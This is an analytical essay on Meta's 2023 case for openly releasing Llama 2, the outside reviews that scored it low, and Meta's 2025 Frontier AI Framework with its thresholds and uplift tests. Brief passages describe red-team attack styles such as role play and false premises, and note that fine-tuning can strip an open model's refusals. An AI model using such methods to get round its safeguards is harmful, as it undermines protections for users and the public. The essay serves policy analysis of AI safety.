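# Meta's 2023 case for open release of Llama 2 as responsible capability scaling, and what became of it

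## October 2023: what the UK government asked and what Meta answered

In October 2023 Meta sent the UK government a written account of how it manages the risks of its AI models. The government had asked leading AI companies for such accounts ahead of the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The first heading in the request was "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance which risks to watch for as models grow stronger, and what to do when they appear. Unlike the other companies, Meta had openly released its leading language model, Llama 2, an approach it calls "open source". It had published the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that others could download, run and modify it.

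Meta's answer on capability scaling is thirteen sentences long. In it, Meta names no risk threshold, meaning a level of danger set in advance that triggers a stated response, and barely argues for open release. Its case for open release as a responsible way to handle growing capability is spread across its answers to other questions. Outside reviewers scored the submission low. Meta published thresholds in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 and adopted looser but more detailed rules in 2026.

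### The request

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, made the request in September 2023. It covered nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling
- model evaluations and red teaming (testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully)
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including the security of model weights
- reporting of vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
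- research on the risks of AI
- prevention and monitoring of misuse
- controls on training data

*Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a UK Government press release of 27 October 2023, named six companies that had answered: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A UK Government index page for the companies' policies also lists a seventh, Inflection. On the same day as the press release, the government published a longer paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which suggested practices for each area. Officials presented these practices as options to choose from and required none of them.

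The paper sets out fairly detailed steps for capability scaling. A company should assess a model's risks, including unlikely but severe harms, before developing it and again before deploying it, and keep monitoring afterwards. It should set risk thresholds in advance, specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree whether a model had crossed one. For each threshold, it should specify mitigations, meaning measures that lower a model's risk, and commit to proceed only with those in place. It should then assess the remaining risk. If a model reaches a threshold and the agreed mitigations are missing, the company should be ready to pause training or reduce access to the model. Officials added that companies should adapt mitigations to each stage of deployment, keep governments informed, and let outsiders verify that they follow their own policy.

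Officials thought it unlikely that any predefined set of tests would reliably catch every risk, and they suggested setting "buffer" thresholds below the dangerous level, so that a company would act before a model reached it.

In the paper, officials paid particular attention to open release, which they classed as irreversible deployment because nobody can recall a model once others hold its weights. They added that users may be able to remove the model's safeguards or give it new and dangerous capabilities. They advised companies to deploy in small or reversible ways first, but accepted that open models bring large benefits to researchers, including safety researchers, and that these may sometimes outweigh the risks. Meta could therefore make a reasonable case for open release, provided it addressed the problem of irreversibility.

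### Llama 2

Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023. The accompanying research paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), describes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Each size came as a base model, which was trained to predict text using 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of publicly available data, and as Llama 2-Chat, which was trained further to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests.

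The licence allowed research and commercial use, with conditions that open source software does not normally carry. Fortune (2023) reported that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for separate permission, a clause that shut out its largest rivals. Meta also forbade licensees to use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The licence incorporated Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, in which users promise not to use the model for violence, terrorism, the exploitation of children or other unlawful purposes. Meta set up an email address for reports of violations, but it could not directly see what people did with copies on their own machines.

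### Thirteen sentences on capability scaling

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a plain-text copy of the submission and dates it 20 October 2023. Meta (2023) began by saying that it had deep experience of building AI with safety as a priority. It said that its Fundamental AI Research team had worked for a decade on safer systems, and that it continued to invest in a Responsible AI Team that deals with matters such as privacy and fairness. Meta said it had built on this foundation for the Llama models and its new consumer features, and had produced "numerous artefacts" that it believed showed how companies can release both open source and consumer products "with safety in mind".

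Only that fourth sentence of the answer mentions open release. The supporting material is in an Annex I, which the AGORA copy omits, but in a later answer Meta describes the Llama 2 research paper, the model card, the responsible use guide for developers, and the licence with its use policy.

Meta then wrote five sentences about the White House commitments, voluntary promises that it and six other companies had made in July. It said it had signed them "in relation to frontier AI systems" and called them an important first step. It said it had joined because they reflected things it had been building into its products for years. It added that they were in line with the values of its five "pillars" of responsible AI and struck a reasonable balance between present concerns and future risks. Meta repeated the first three sentences nearly word for word in three of its other answers.

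Meta ended its answer by saying that responsible AI work is iterative and requires the company to keep adapting. It said the AI community was turning to the next generation of the technology, and that the summit would be an excellent opportunity to explore what adaptations might be necessary. Meta said it was excited to take part.

In its answer, Meta said it would adapt, but it did not name any capability it would watch for, any test result that would trigger a safeguard, or any condition under which it would pause training or withhold weights.

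The government's paper came out a week after the date on Meta's answer, so it would be harsh to mark the answer against each practice in the paper. But the request had included the heading "responsible capability scaling", and a worked example was already public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published a scaling policy on 19 September, and it sent the government its answers on 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" by their potential for catastrophe and committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for a level. The policy had its own weaknesses. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's review, urged Anthropic to define thresholds that others could verify, and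 PC Gamer reports that Anthropic has since dropped the commitment to pause.

### Which models the White House commitments covered

Meta had set no thresholds of its own and based its answer about stronger models on the White House commitments, so the answer's scope depends largely on which models those commitments covered. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight commitments, including red teaming for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, protection of unreleased weights, rewards for people who report faults, and public reports on significant new models. Under a scope clause, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause names GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of released models that a new model would have to surpass.

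Llama 2 did not surpass the leading models of the day. Touvron and colleagues compared its largest version with OpenAI's GPT-4 and acknowledged "a large gap in performance". Llama 2 scored 68.9 against GPT-4's 86.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 29.9 against 67.0 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The commitments on testing and reporting therefore did not apply to the one model that Meta cited as proof of its care. The UK government had asked about frontier AI, which it defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Most of Meta's evidence concerned Llama 2, which did not meet that definition.

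Meta did not claim otherwise, and it deserves some credit for testing Llama 2 when no commitment required it to. But the commitments it signed in July might not have covered its next model either. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, commented in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the clause left out every system no more capable than GPT-4. On that reading, Meta could release a much stronger successor to Llama 2 and owe nothing under the model-specific commitments, as long as the model did not surpass GPT-4. The September version of the text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it would have covered a stronger successor to Llama 2 however far it trailed the leading models.

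Even for models above the line, the commitments contain no rule about open release. A company must protect its unreleased weights from thieves and insiders, but it can publish them without breaking its commitments. In its announcement, the White House referred to releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre, director of studies at CNAS, called that wording "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments".

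### The evidence from Llama 2

Meta gave much more detail under model evaluations and red teaming, most of it taken from the Llama 2 paper. The company had sorted the harms it considered into three categories: illicit and criminal activities, such as terrorism and human trafficking; hateful and harmful activities, such as defamation and self-harm; and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Within each category, it tried different styles of attack, including false premises, misspellings, metaphor, role play and non-English prompts.

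Touvron and colleagues explain how this work shaped Llama 2-Chat. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, along with safe answers to them, and the researchers trained the model on the pairs. Next, annotators compared several of the model's replies to a hostile prompt and picked the safest. The researchers trained a second model to predict those choices and used its scores to train Llama 2-Chat to give safer replies. Finally, they put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of hostile prompts, collected the better answers that resulted, and trained Llama 2-Chat to produce them without the instruction.

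More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including employees, contractors and staff of outside vendors. The researchers counted how many prompts per person per hour produced an answer that broke the rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so a tester could still get such an answer roughly once every two hours.

Meta gave far less detail about weapons, the harms for which a threshold would matter most. It tested whether its models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and told the government that the findings were "marginal" and that it had "mitigated" them. Meta copied this wording from the research paper, and neither the paper nor its answer to the government describes the tests or gives any results. Neither includes a baseline, such as what the same person could have found with a search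 engine, so "marginal" is hard to interpret. The paper's list of the red teamers' specialisms includes cybersecurity, election fraud and creative writing but not biology, chemistry or nuclear physics, though the list may not be complete.

Meta also cited a public exercise held in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where, by Meta's account, over 2,500 hackers tested Llama 2 and models from other companies. The exercise took place weeks after Llama 2's release, so its findings could improve later models but could not inform the decision to publish the weights or change copies that people had already downloaded.

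A further problem is that Meta applied safety training only to Llama 2-Chat but also published the base models, so anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without refusals could use a base model instead of removing the safety training from the chat version. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about social groups, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version of the same size. Touvron and colleagues warned developers to add their own mitigations before deploying a base model.

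### The argument for open release

Meta's direct argument for openness appears under the heading on vulnerabilities, after a list of channels for users to report problems. The company wrote that its thousands of open source releases had helped it and other developers build safer and more robust systems, and that thousands of outside contributors help it find risks more quickly and work to mitigate them. It conceded that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences". For those that are, it said, openness draws on the knowledge of academics, civil society and others, and lets the community improve safety faster.

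In the research paper, Touvron and colleagues also argued that open release spreads expertise beyond the big technology companies and spares small businesses costs that would otherwise keep them out. They believed it would be a net benefit to society "when done safely".

Meta never joined these pieces together. Put in order, they make an argument like this:

1. Meta tested Llama 2 for a range of harms before release and trained the chat model to avoid them.
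2. The weapons tests turned up little, and Meta dealt with what they did turn up.
3. Once the weights are public, many outside users find and fix faults faster than one company could.
4. The licence, the use policy and the developers' guide steer those users towards safe practice.
5. For models beyond the industry frontier, Meta has signed the White House commitments.
6. Therefore Meta can go on releasing suitable models openly as they grow more capable, and do so responsibly.

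The third premise is the main support for openness itself, and it relies heavily on experience with software. When someone reports a bug in an open source program, the maintainers fix it and users install the new version. Michael Depp of CNAS pointed out that with an open model such as Llama 2, each user is responsible for patching, so a careless report can simply alert bad actors to a weakness. A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user with one change.

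Some users want behaviour that a model's developer has suppressed, and a use policy does little to restrain people who set out to break it. Fist explained that a person with access to an openly released model can bring such behaviour back by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it a little further. According to Scharre, an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant appeared online within a day of the release.

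The premise holds up only for research, where the benefit of open release is considerable. Outsiders can examine a model they hold far more closely than one they can only query. Meta could cite researchers at UC Berkeley who had used Llama 2 to test a draft standard for managing AI risk. Such work makes future models safer but does much less for the safety of copies already in circulation.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because the first two premises are findings about one family of models in the summer of 2023. They may well justify the release of Llama 2, but they cannot show that a more capable successor would be safe to release. To show that, Meta would have to run the tests again and know beforehand what result would make it withhold the weights. Its concession implies that some models should stay closed, but it gave the government no way to tell which.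 The fifth premise does not solve this problem, because the commitments would not cover a successor at or below GPT-4's level and they leave the decision to publish with the company.

In Meta's defence, Llama 2 was weaker than models the public could already use, so thresholds for catastrophic risk would probably have changed nothing that year. Officials also admitted that the science of evaluation was young, but they recommended dealing with this by setting cautious thresholds and revising them often. Open release strengthens the case for doing so early, because Meta cannot withdraw released weights if it discovers a danger late, as it could with a model kept on its own servers.

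Meta delayed releasing the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 because it had not had time to red-team the model sufficiently, as Touvron and colleagues disclosed in a footnote. This amounts to a working rule of no release before testing, and it would have been Meta's best evidence for its answer on capability scaling, but the company left it out of the submission. Even this rule covers only models whose testing is unfinished, and gives no guidance on what to do if completed tests find problems.

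## October 2023 to 2025: how outside reviewers rated Meta's answers

Within days of the government publishing the companies' answers, 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, scored them against the practices in the official paper. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published the results as *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Meta scored 48%, the lowest of the six companies assessed. The researchers did not score Inflection.

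### The Leverhulme comparison

The group included academics, specialists in AI regulation, forecasters and people who work on the security of language models. They counted 42 practices in the government's paper. For each practice, a company earned 2 points if its published policy met it, 1 if the policy "maybe" met it and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The reviewers set grades from A for 90% or more to F for less than 50%.

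Their percentages correspond to these totals and grades:

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F |

Two more points would have lifted Meta to an E.

Meta's score of 48% is its share of the available points, with two points for each practice met and one for each "maybe". A company could reach Meta's 40 points by meeting 20 practices and failing the other 22, or by getting a "maybe" on 40 of them. Meta therefore fully met at most 20 practices, and perhaps far fewer. The reviewers themselves treated points as practices met when they wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices. Anthropic's 69 points are consistent with fully meeting 27 to 34 practices, or 64% to 81%.

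The scoring was crude in other ways too. The reviewers gave every practice the same weight, so a clear process for receiving bug reports counted as much as preparations to pause development. They described the 42 practices as policies that frontier companies "should be following", whereas officials had offered them as options to choose from. Because the reviewers marked what companies had written, a company with a short answer could lose points for work it had done but not described. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review, invited criticism and published the scoring spreadsheet so that readers could substitute their own marks.

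Meta scored well on research into AI risks and lost points mainly on securing model weights and preventing misuse. Capability scaling, where Meta had named no thresholds, was a weak area for almost every company, since only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. These three companies lost points mainly on capability scaling but still scored 74% or 75% overall.

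The reviewers gave the marks for each heading only in the spreadsheet, but the totals show that Meta lost most of its points outside capability scaling. It lost 44 points in all, and the seven practices under that heading were worth 14 points together, so it lost at least 30 under other headings.

### What Meta wrote about weights and misuse

Meta told the government that it protects its computing environments according to the sensitivity of each project, with physical security and programmes to detect insider threats. It made firmer promises about unreleased weights, saying it would treat them as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and work with them in a secure environment. These promises covered only frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments", so under the July wording they excluded any model that did not surpass the industry's best.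 Meta took much of the language from the commitments, including the "robust insider threat detection program", and added little about how it would carry them out.

Officials had suggested eight security practices, including checks on suppliers and plans for responding to incidents that involve AI. Meta mentioned neither of these two. An open developer has good reason to do both, because it holds every model privately before release, and the UK Government warned that thieves might take a model before its developer had added important safeguards. An open developer also needs to secure the weights of any model it decides is too dangerous to publish.

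Meta's entire answer on monitoring for misuse was "See response above," which referred to its answer on vulnerabilities. There, Meta listed its channels for reporting problems and then argued for open source. Some of these channels are relevant to misuse, including the email address for violations of Llama 2's use policy and a way for users of Meta's own chat products to flag harmful replies for human review. But Meta would learn of misuse through them only if someone reported it. Meta did not mention filters or restrictions on abusive accounts, although it could use both in its own apps.

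### Was the test fair to open release?

Some of the lost marks follow from open release itself. Officials wrote the section on misuse mainly for models that a company runs on its own servers and lets customers query through an API, a connection between computer programs. They suggested six practices:

- monitoring for misuse
- filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
- further measures against harmful outputs, such as fine-tuning
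- restricting the access of suspicious users
- preparing to withdraw a model quickly or return to an earlier version
- reviewing whether the safeguards work and are worth their costs

A developer that releases a model openly can train it to refuse harmful requests before release and study how people misuse it afterwards. It can publish filters but cannot make anyone run them. It also cannot withdraw a copy or suspend the user who holds it.

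The UK Government acknowledged the difference in a passage that the Leverhulme reviewers reprinted beneath Meta's score. It wrote that open access to low-risk models may improve understanding of AI safety, because more people can examine and test them. It also wrote that open developers usually have less oversight of what users do, so many methods for preventing misuse of higher-risk models are "unavailable" to them. They can still try to enforce their licences. A company that offers a model through an API can see how people use it, keep more control over its safeguards, and update or withdraw it after deployment. People who download a model's weights can remove its safety training.

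Meta would have scored poorly even without the misuse heading. The six practices under that heading carried 12 points. If Meta earned none of them, its 40 points would be out of a possible 72, or 56%. Any points it did earn there, for example for the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, would bring the adjusted score below 56%. The practice on withdrawing models also did little to separate Meta from its rivals, because none of the six companies met it, including those that could easily have done so.

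Defenders of open release can fairly object that the six practices leave out outside scrutiny, which is also a safeguard. But Meta chose a method of release that rules out several ways of limiting harm, and a review can reasonably mark it down for that. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the model is, which the Leverhulme scores did not measure. Officials saw openness as a benefit in low-risk models but the loss of control as a problem in higher-risk ones. The marks Meta lost on misuse therefore probably overstate the risk from Llama 2, which was weaker than models already on the market, but they would be a better guide to the risk from a much stronger successor.

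### A harsher review from MIRI

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, thought that none of the companies' policies came close to adequate. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he wrote that he would give all of the companies an F, though some a much higher F than others, and that Meta had "the worst stated policy, far worse than Amazon's". He based his ranking on a skim of the documents and some knowledge of the companies, and he did not explain Meta's place in it in detail.

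Matthew Gray, whose comments Soares included, had read the policies more closely. He also put Meta last and summed up its answer as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points." Gray did not list those points, but Meta's answer on misuse fits the description, because it answered a question about monitoring by referring officials to a passage that defends openness.

Soares already had strong views about open release when he ranked the companies. He wanted an indefinite pause in work towards smarter-than-human AI, and he believed that publishing weights already did more harm than good. He argued that AI would eventually become so capable that publishing its weights would effectively guarantee human extinction. Someone who rejects that forecast has less reason to trust his ranking. But the Leverhulme reviewers did not rely on his forecast, and they also ranked Meta last and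 Amazon second to last.

The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all judged the same short document. In his comments for MIRI, Gray warned that written policies offer little to evaluate unless a company resists the questions or gives a plainly foolish answer. He thought a meaningful comparison would have to include the companies' track records and other statements.

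### Meta's defence in the House of Lords

On 14 November 2023, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, defended open release before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. He appeared alongside Owen Larter, Microsoft's director of public policy for responsible AI. Their exchanges with members are in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

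The Bishop of Leeds asked whether open or closed models offered the better balance between innovation and risk. Sherman repeated Meta's earlier points that open release helps small businesses take part and lets a wide community improve the technology faster. For example, he said, Meta's first Llama model had needed a great deal of computing power until outside developers made it run on a laptop. He compared open models with the open source software behind the internet, which he said people consider secure because it is open. He also said that governments and researchers can better understand how open models work. He acknowledged that Meta's motives were "not only altruistic", since the company benefits from outside improvements and from tools that help people create content for its platforms.

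The laptop example also shows that a developer gives up some control over a model by releasing its weights. Outsiders changed who could run the model and on what equipment, which Sherman said was "not something we did". The UK Government had suggested that companies carry out new risk assessments when fine-tuning or other substantial changes could make a model more dangerous. Once the weights are public, other people can make such changes without the developer knowing.

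The bishop then quoted Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, as saying that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch". Sherman accepted that open source brings additional challenges and said that a company must think carefully before release. He wanted the discussion to move from general fears to specific risks, the tools for assessing them and the steps to reduce them. Those steps, he said, might include limiting a release or withholding the model.

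Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model as it would any other product. Sherman said that depended on the technology and how people were using it, then described checks before release, guidance for developers, output filters and licence terms. None of these would retrieve weights that someone had already downloaded.

Sherman went beyond the October submission in some respects. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that filtering a model's outputs, which the company had left out of its answer on misuse, was "particularly critical" for a global platform like Meta's. He said Meta was "not dogmatic" about open source and had already decided against it in some cases, though he gave no examples. He objected to compulsory licences, which he thought only large companies could manage, but supported rules under which companies would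 assess their models in advance and take on further duties if a model reached a certain threshold. Regulators could check the work afterwards. His support for thresholds was clearer than anything in the submission, but he did not propose one for Meta's own models.

Larter was more cautious about the strongest models. He said Microsoft supported open source and published some of its own models. But he said the next generation might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and that developers would need to be very careful about releasing such models openly. He favoured a licensing system that required thorough testing before their release.

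### The 2025 study of the White House commitments

Meta had based much of its submission on the White House commitments, and researchers later checked how far companies had kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest through discussion.

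Meta satisfied 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7%, compared with an average of 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%. Among the six companies in the Leverhulme comparison, Meta still came last, this time level with Amazon. (In a broader rating of nine companies in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta came fourth with a D+.)

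The rise from 48% to 66.7% does not show that Meta improved. The Leverhulme reviewers had marked a single set of answers, while Wang and colleagues could draw on more than a year of further publications. The two lists of requirements also differed. UK officials had taken six of their nine headings from the July commitments and added capability scaling, misuse and training data. The 2025 study therefore had no heading for misuse monitoring, one of the two areas where Meta had lost the most marks.

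The other area, weight security, was again Meta's weakest. Meta scored zero on all three indicators, which covered secure working practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. Wang and colleagues found no specific statement that Meta applied such practices to its Llama models. On the other two indicators, they found that Meta had stated an intention but given no public evidence of carrying it out. Meta had made both promises to the UK government 14 months earlier, in October 2023.

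Meta's zero does not show that its security was poor, because the companies had not promised to publish details of their security. Wang and colleagues also accepted that publishing too much could help thieves. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was either 17% or 22.9%, because the paper gives two conflicting scores for Palantir, a data analytics company. Still, some disclosure was evidently possible, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators.

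Open release doesn't explain the result either, because the commitment covers only unreleased weights. Anyone could already download Llama 3.3, Meta's leading model at the time, so the missing evidence matters more for models that Meta was still training and any it might decide were too dangerous to release.

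## 2024 to February 2025: from general assurances to the Frontier AI Framework

In March 2024 Meta defended open release to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked for comments as it prepared a report to the President on powerful models with widely available weights. Meta made its case at much greater length than it had to the UK government five months earlier. It also added an argument missing from the 2023 submission, that officials should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Meta later built this argument into its own rules.

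### The marginal-risk argument

Meta proposed comparing open models with older technology and with closed models. Its example of older technology was phishing emails, which criminals used to steal passwords or money long before language models existed. Meta argued that a model may help criminals write better emails in greater numbers, but the harm comes only when someone acts on the message, and defences such as multifactor authentication work whether a person or a model wrote it. Meta also pointed out that closed models' weights can leak, insiders can steal them, and users can get round API safeguards.

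Phishing is an easy case for this argument because criminals already do it well. The result could be different for a weapon that very few people can build, and Meta gave no worked example from biology or chemistry. Meta also compared open release with the possibility that a closed model leaks. Because a leak is not certain and a release is, that comparison needs an estimate of how likely leaks are, which Meta did not offer.

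Meta made two concessions that weaken its earlier comparison with open source software. It acknowledged that the developer of an open model cannot issue patches as a software maker can. It also said it knew of no way to regain control of released weights that would withstand a determined, well-resourced actor. It said it therefore concentrated on assessing models before release and learning from outside users afterwards.

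Meta wrote that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced" and gave examples, which Rob Sherman had not done in the House of Lords. It had published only a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, an audio generator that people might use to impersonate others, and had given a small group of researchers access to the model. It had also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Neither was a general-purpose language model.

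Meta still had no threshold for its language models. It urged the NTIA to work with the US standards agency, NIST, on common tests and "standard thresholds", which would help Meta decide how and whether to release certain models. But Meta thought requiring particular benchmarks was premature, and said it made release decisions case by case.

### The promise made in Seoul

Two months later, Meta agreed to set thresholds itself. It and 15 other companies promised in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each company would state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it had chosen them and give examples. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

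The commitments were voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds, but they required that it "be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". In a UK government press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe.

### How the framework works

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit. The framework starts from six catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which set out how a certain kind of attacker might use a model to cause it. Meta then gives examples of enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need for the scenario to work.

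| Outcome | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|
| Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | Solving complex hacking challenges at the level of a professional |
| Automated discovery and use of critical, unknown software flaws before defenders can patch them | Finding and exploiting flaws in real, complex code |
| Widespread economic damage through long-running scams | Carrying out multi-step plans with web tools and no human help |
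| Spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Explaining technical information to non-experts |
| Spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled groups | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty |
| Development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled groups | Using biological design tools |

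A risk must meet four criteria to be included:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently achieve the outcome as described, at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost, with existing tools and resources.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm would strike at once, or would become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

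Many companies define their thresholds by what a model can do. Meta gave several reasons for basing its own on outcomes instead. People can use the same capability for good or ill, so judging by capability alone may overstate the danger. Capabilities also change quickly, while the outcomes worth preventing tend to stay the same. Meta also wanted to concentrate on the most urgent threats and avoid holding back harmless models. But outsiders can check a test score more easily than a judgement about what attackers would achieve. Meta also withheld the detailed steps of its scenarios, citing the need to balance transparency with security.

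Meta first tests an early version of the model. If the model lacks the enabling capabilities for a scenario, Meta continues training and monitors how those capabilities develop. If it performs well enough on them, Meta tests whether it would enable an attacker to carry out the scenario. This may involve studies of uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than with the tools they already have. Testers also consider tools an attacker might add to the model and how Meta plans to release it. A leadership team then approves the release, orders more tests or requires further mitigations.

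The results place the model at one of three levels:

| Level | Effect of the model | Response | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Do not release | A core research team |
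| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release strategy |

Meta says a model must be an "essential controlling factor" in a scenario to "uniquely enable" it, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

### One model, four results

Suppose Meta trains a model and plans to publish its weights. One of its threat scenarios involves small groups with low or moderate skill consistently carrying out complex biological laboratory procedures. An early version of the model can reproduce the written procedures but cannot interpret images of experiments, so Meta continues training. A later version can do both, so Meta runs an uplift study with a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. Some volunteers use the new model, and a control group uses textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

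If both groups perform equally badly, the model gives no significant uplift, so it is at the moderate level for this scenario and Meta can publish the weights.

If the volunteers with the model complete many more steps but still cannot finish the procedure, the model is at the high risk level. Meta must then reduce the risk to moderate before releasing the model. Training it to refuse dangerous requests might be enough for a product on Meta's own servers, but would do much less to reduce the risk of an open release.

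If most volunteers with the model finish the procedure and nobody in the control group does, the model appears to uniquely enable the scenario. Meta then pauses development, tries to mitigate the risk and looks for other barriers to a catastrophe, such as the difficulty of obtaining restricted materials. If it finds one, it adds a new threat scenario to the framework and tests the model again, which may lower the model's risk rating to high. Otherwise, development stays paused until Meta has adequate mitigations.

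If another company has already released an equally capable model, the control group can use that one, and most people in both groups finish the procedure. Meta's model then adds little, so it counts as moderate risk and Meta can publish it, even though its capabilities are the same as in the previous case.

### Marginal risk as a rule

The last result follows from the marginal-risk argument of 2024. The "uniquely enable" test and the uplift studies compare each model with what is already available. The "net new" criterion applies the same reasoning to the list of outcomes. Meta said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria, so it could drop an outcome if existing tools had made that outcome achievable.

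A good argument for this is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects few people and deprives researchers and small businesses of its benefits. But the standard for comparison rises with every release. One company can cite a rival's model to justify its own, and the rival can then do the same. Each release could add an insignificant amount of risk, but together they could add a great deal.

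Other developers had limited this problem by using baselines that would not change if a competitor released a dangerous model. OpenAI measured help for novices making biological or chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI.

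Meta also counted "existing AI models" among the control group's resources without distinguishing open models from closed ones. If Meta published a model no more capable than a closed one, attackers would still gain a copy that nobody could monitor or withdraw. Comparing capabilities alone would miss that risk.

### What changed from 2023

Meta's case for the benefits of openness had changed little since its 2023 submission, but *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the framework, put more emphasis on national interest. It described open sourcing AI as "not optional" and essential to American leadership. In the framework itself, Meta said it intended "to continue to openly release models".

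Meta's rule for withholding some models was new. In 2023 it had only conceded that some models should stay closed. Now it named the harms it would test for and the result that would prevent a release. It also promised to stop developing a model in the extreme case. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 company policies it compared, including Meta's.

### Gaps in the wording

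Meta gave no numerical measure of "significant uplift", explaining that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to provide one. It left the final assessment to senior decision-makers advised by experts. Meta's account of the science was fair, and most other companies' thresholds were also qualitative. But in 2023 UK officials had suggested setting thresholds so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether they had been met. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether uplift was "significant", and an outsider would struggle to show that Meta had broken its rule.

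Meta also gave two definitions of frontier AI. The framework's introduction covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, the same wording as in the Seoul commitments. The glossary included only models that "exceed" them, which excluded models that equalled the best. Meta quoted the narrower version as its 2025 definition in the change log of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 text in April 2026. Under either definition, the framework would not cover an open model that trailed the leading closed ones, as Llama 2 had.

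It is unclear whether "do not release" would keep a high-risk model out of Meta's own products. The glossary counts use in those products as a form of release, and the table restricts access to a core research team, which suggests that it would. Elsewhere, though, Meta promised only not to release such a model "externally", which the glossary uses to mean giving models to outside partners or the public. Both readings forbid publishing the weights, but the narrower one might still let Meta put the model into WhatsApp or Instagram.

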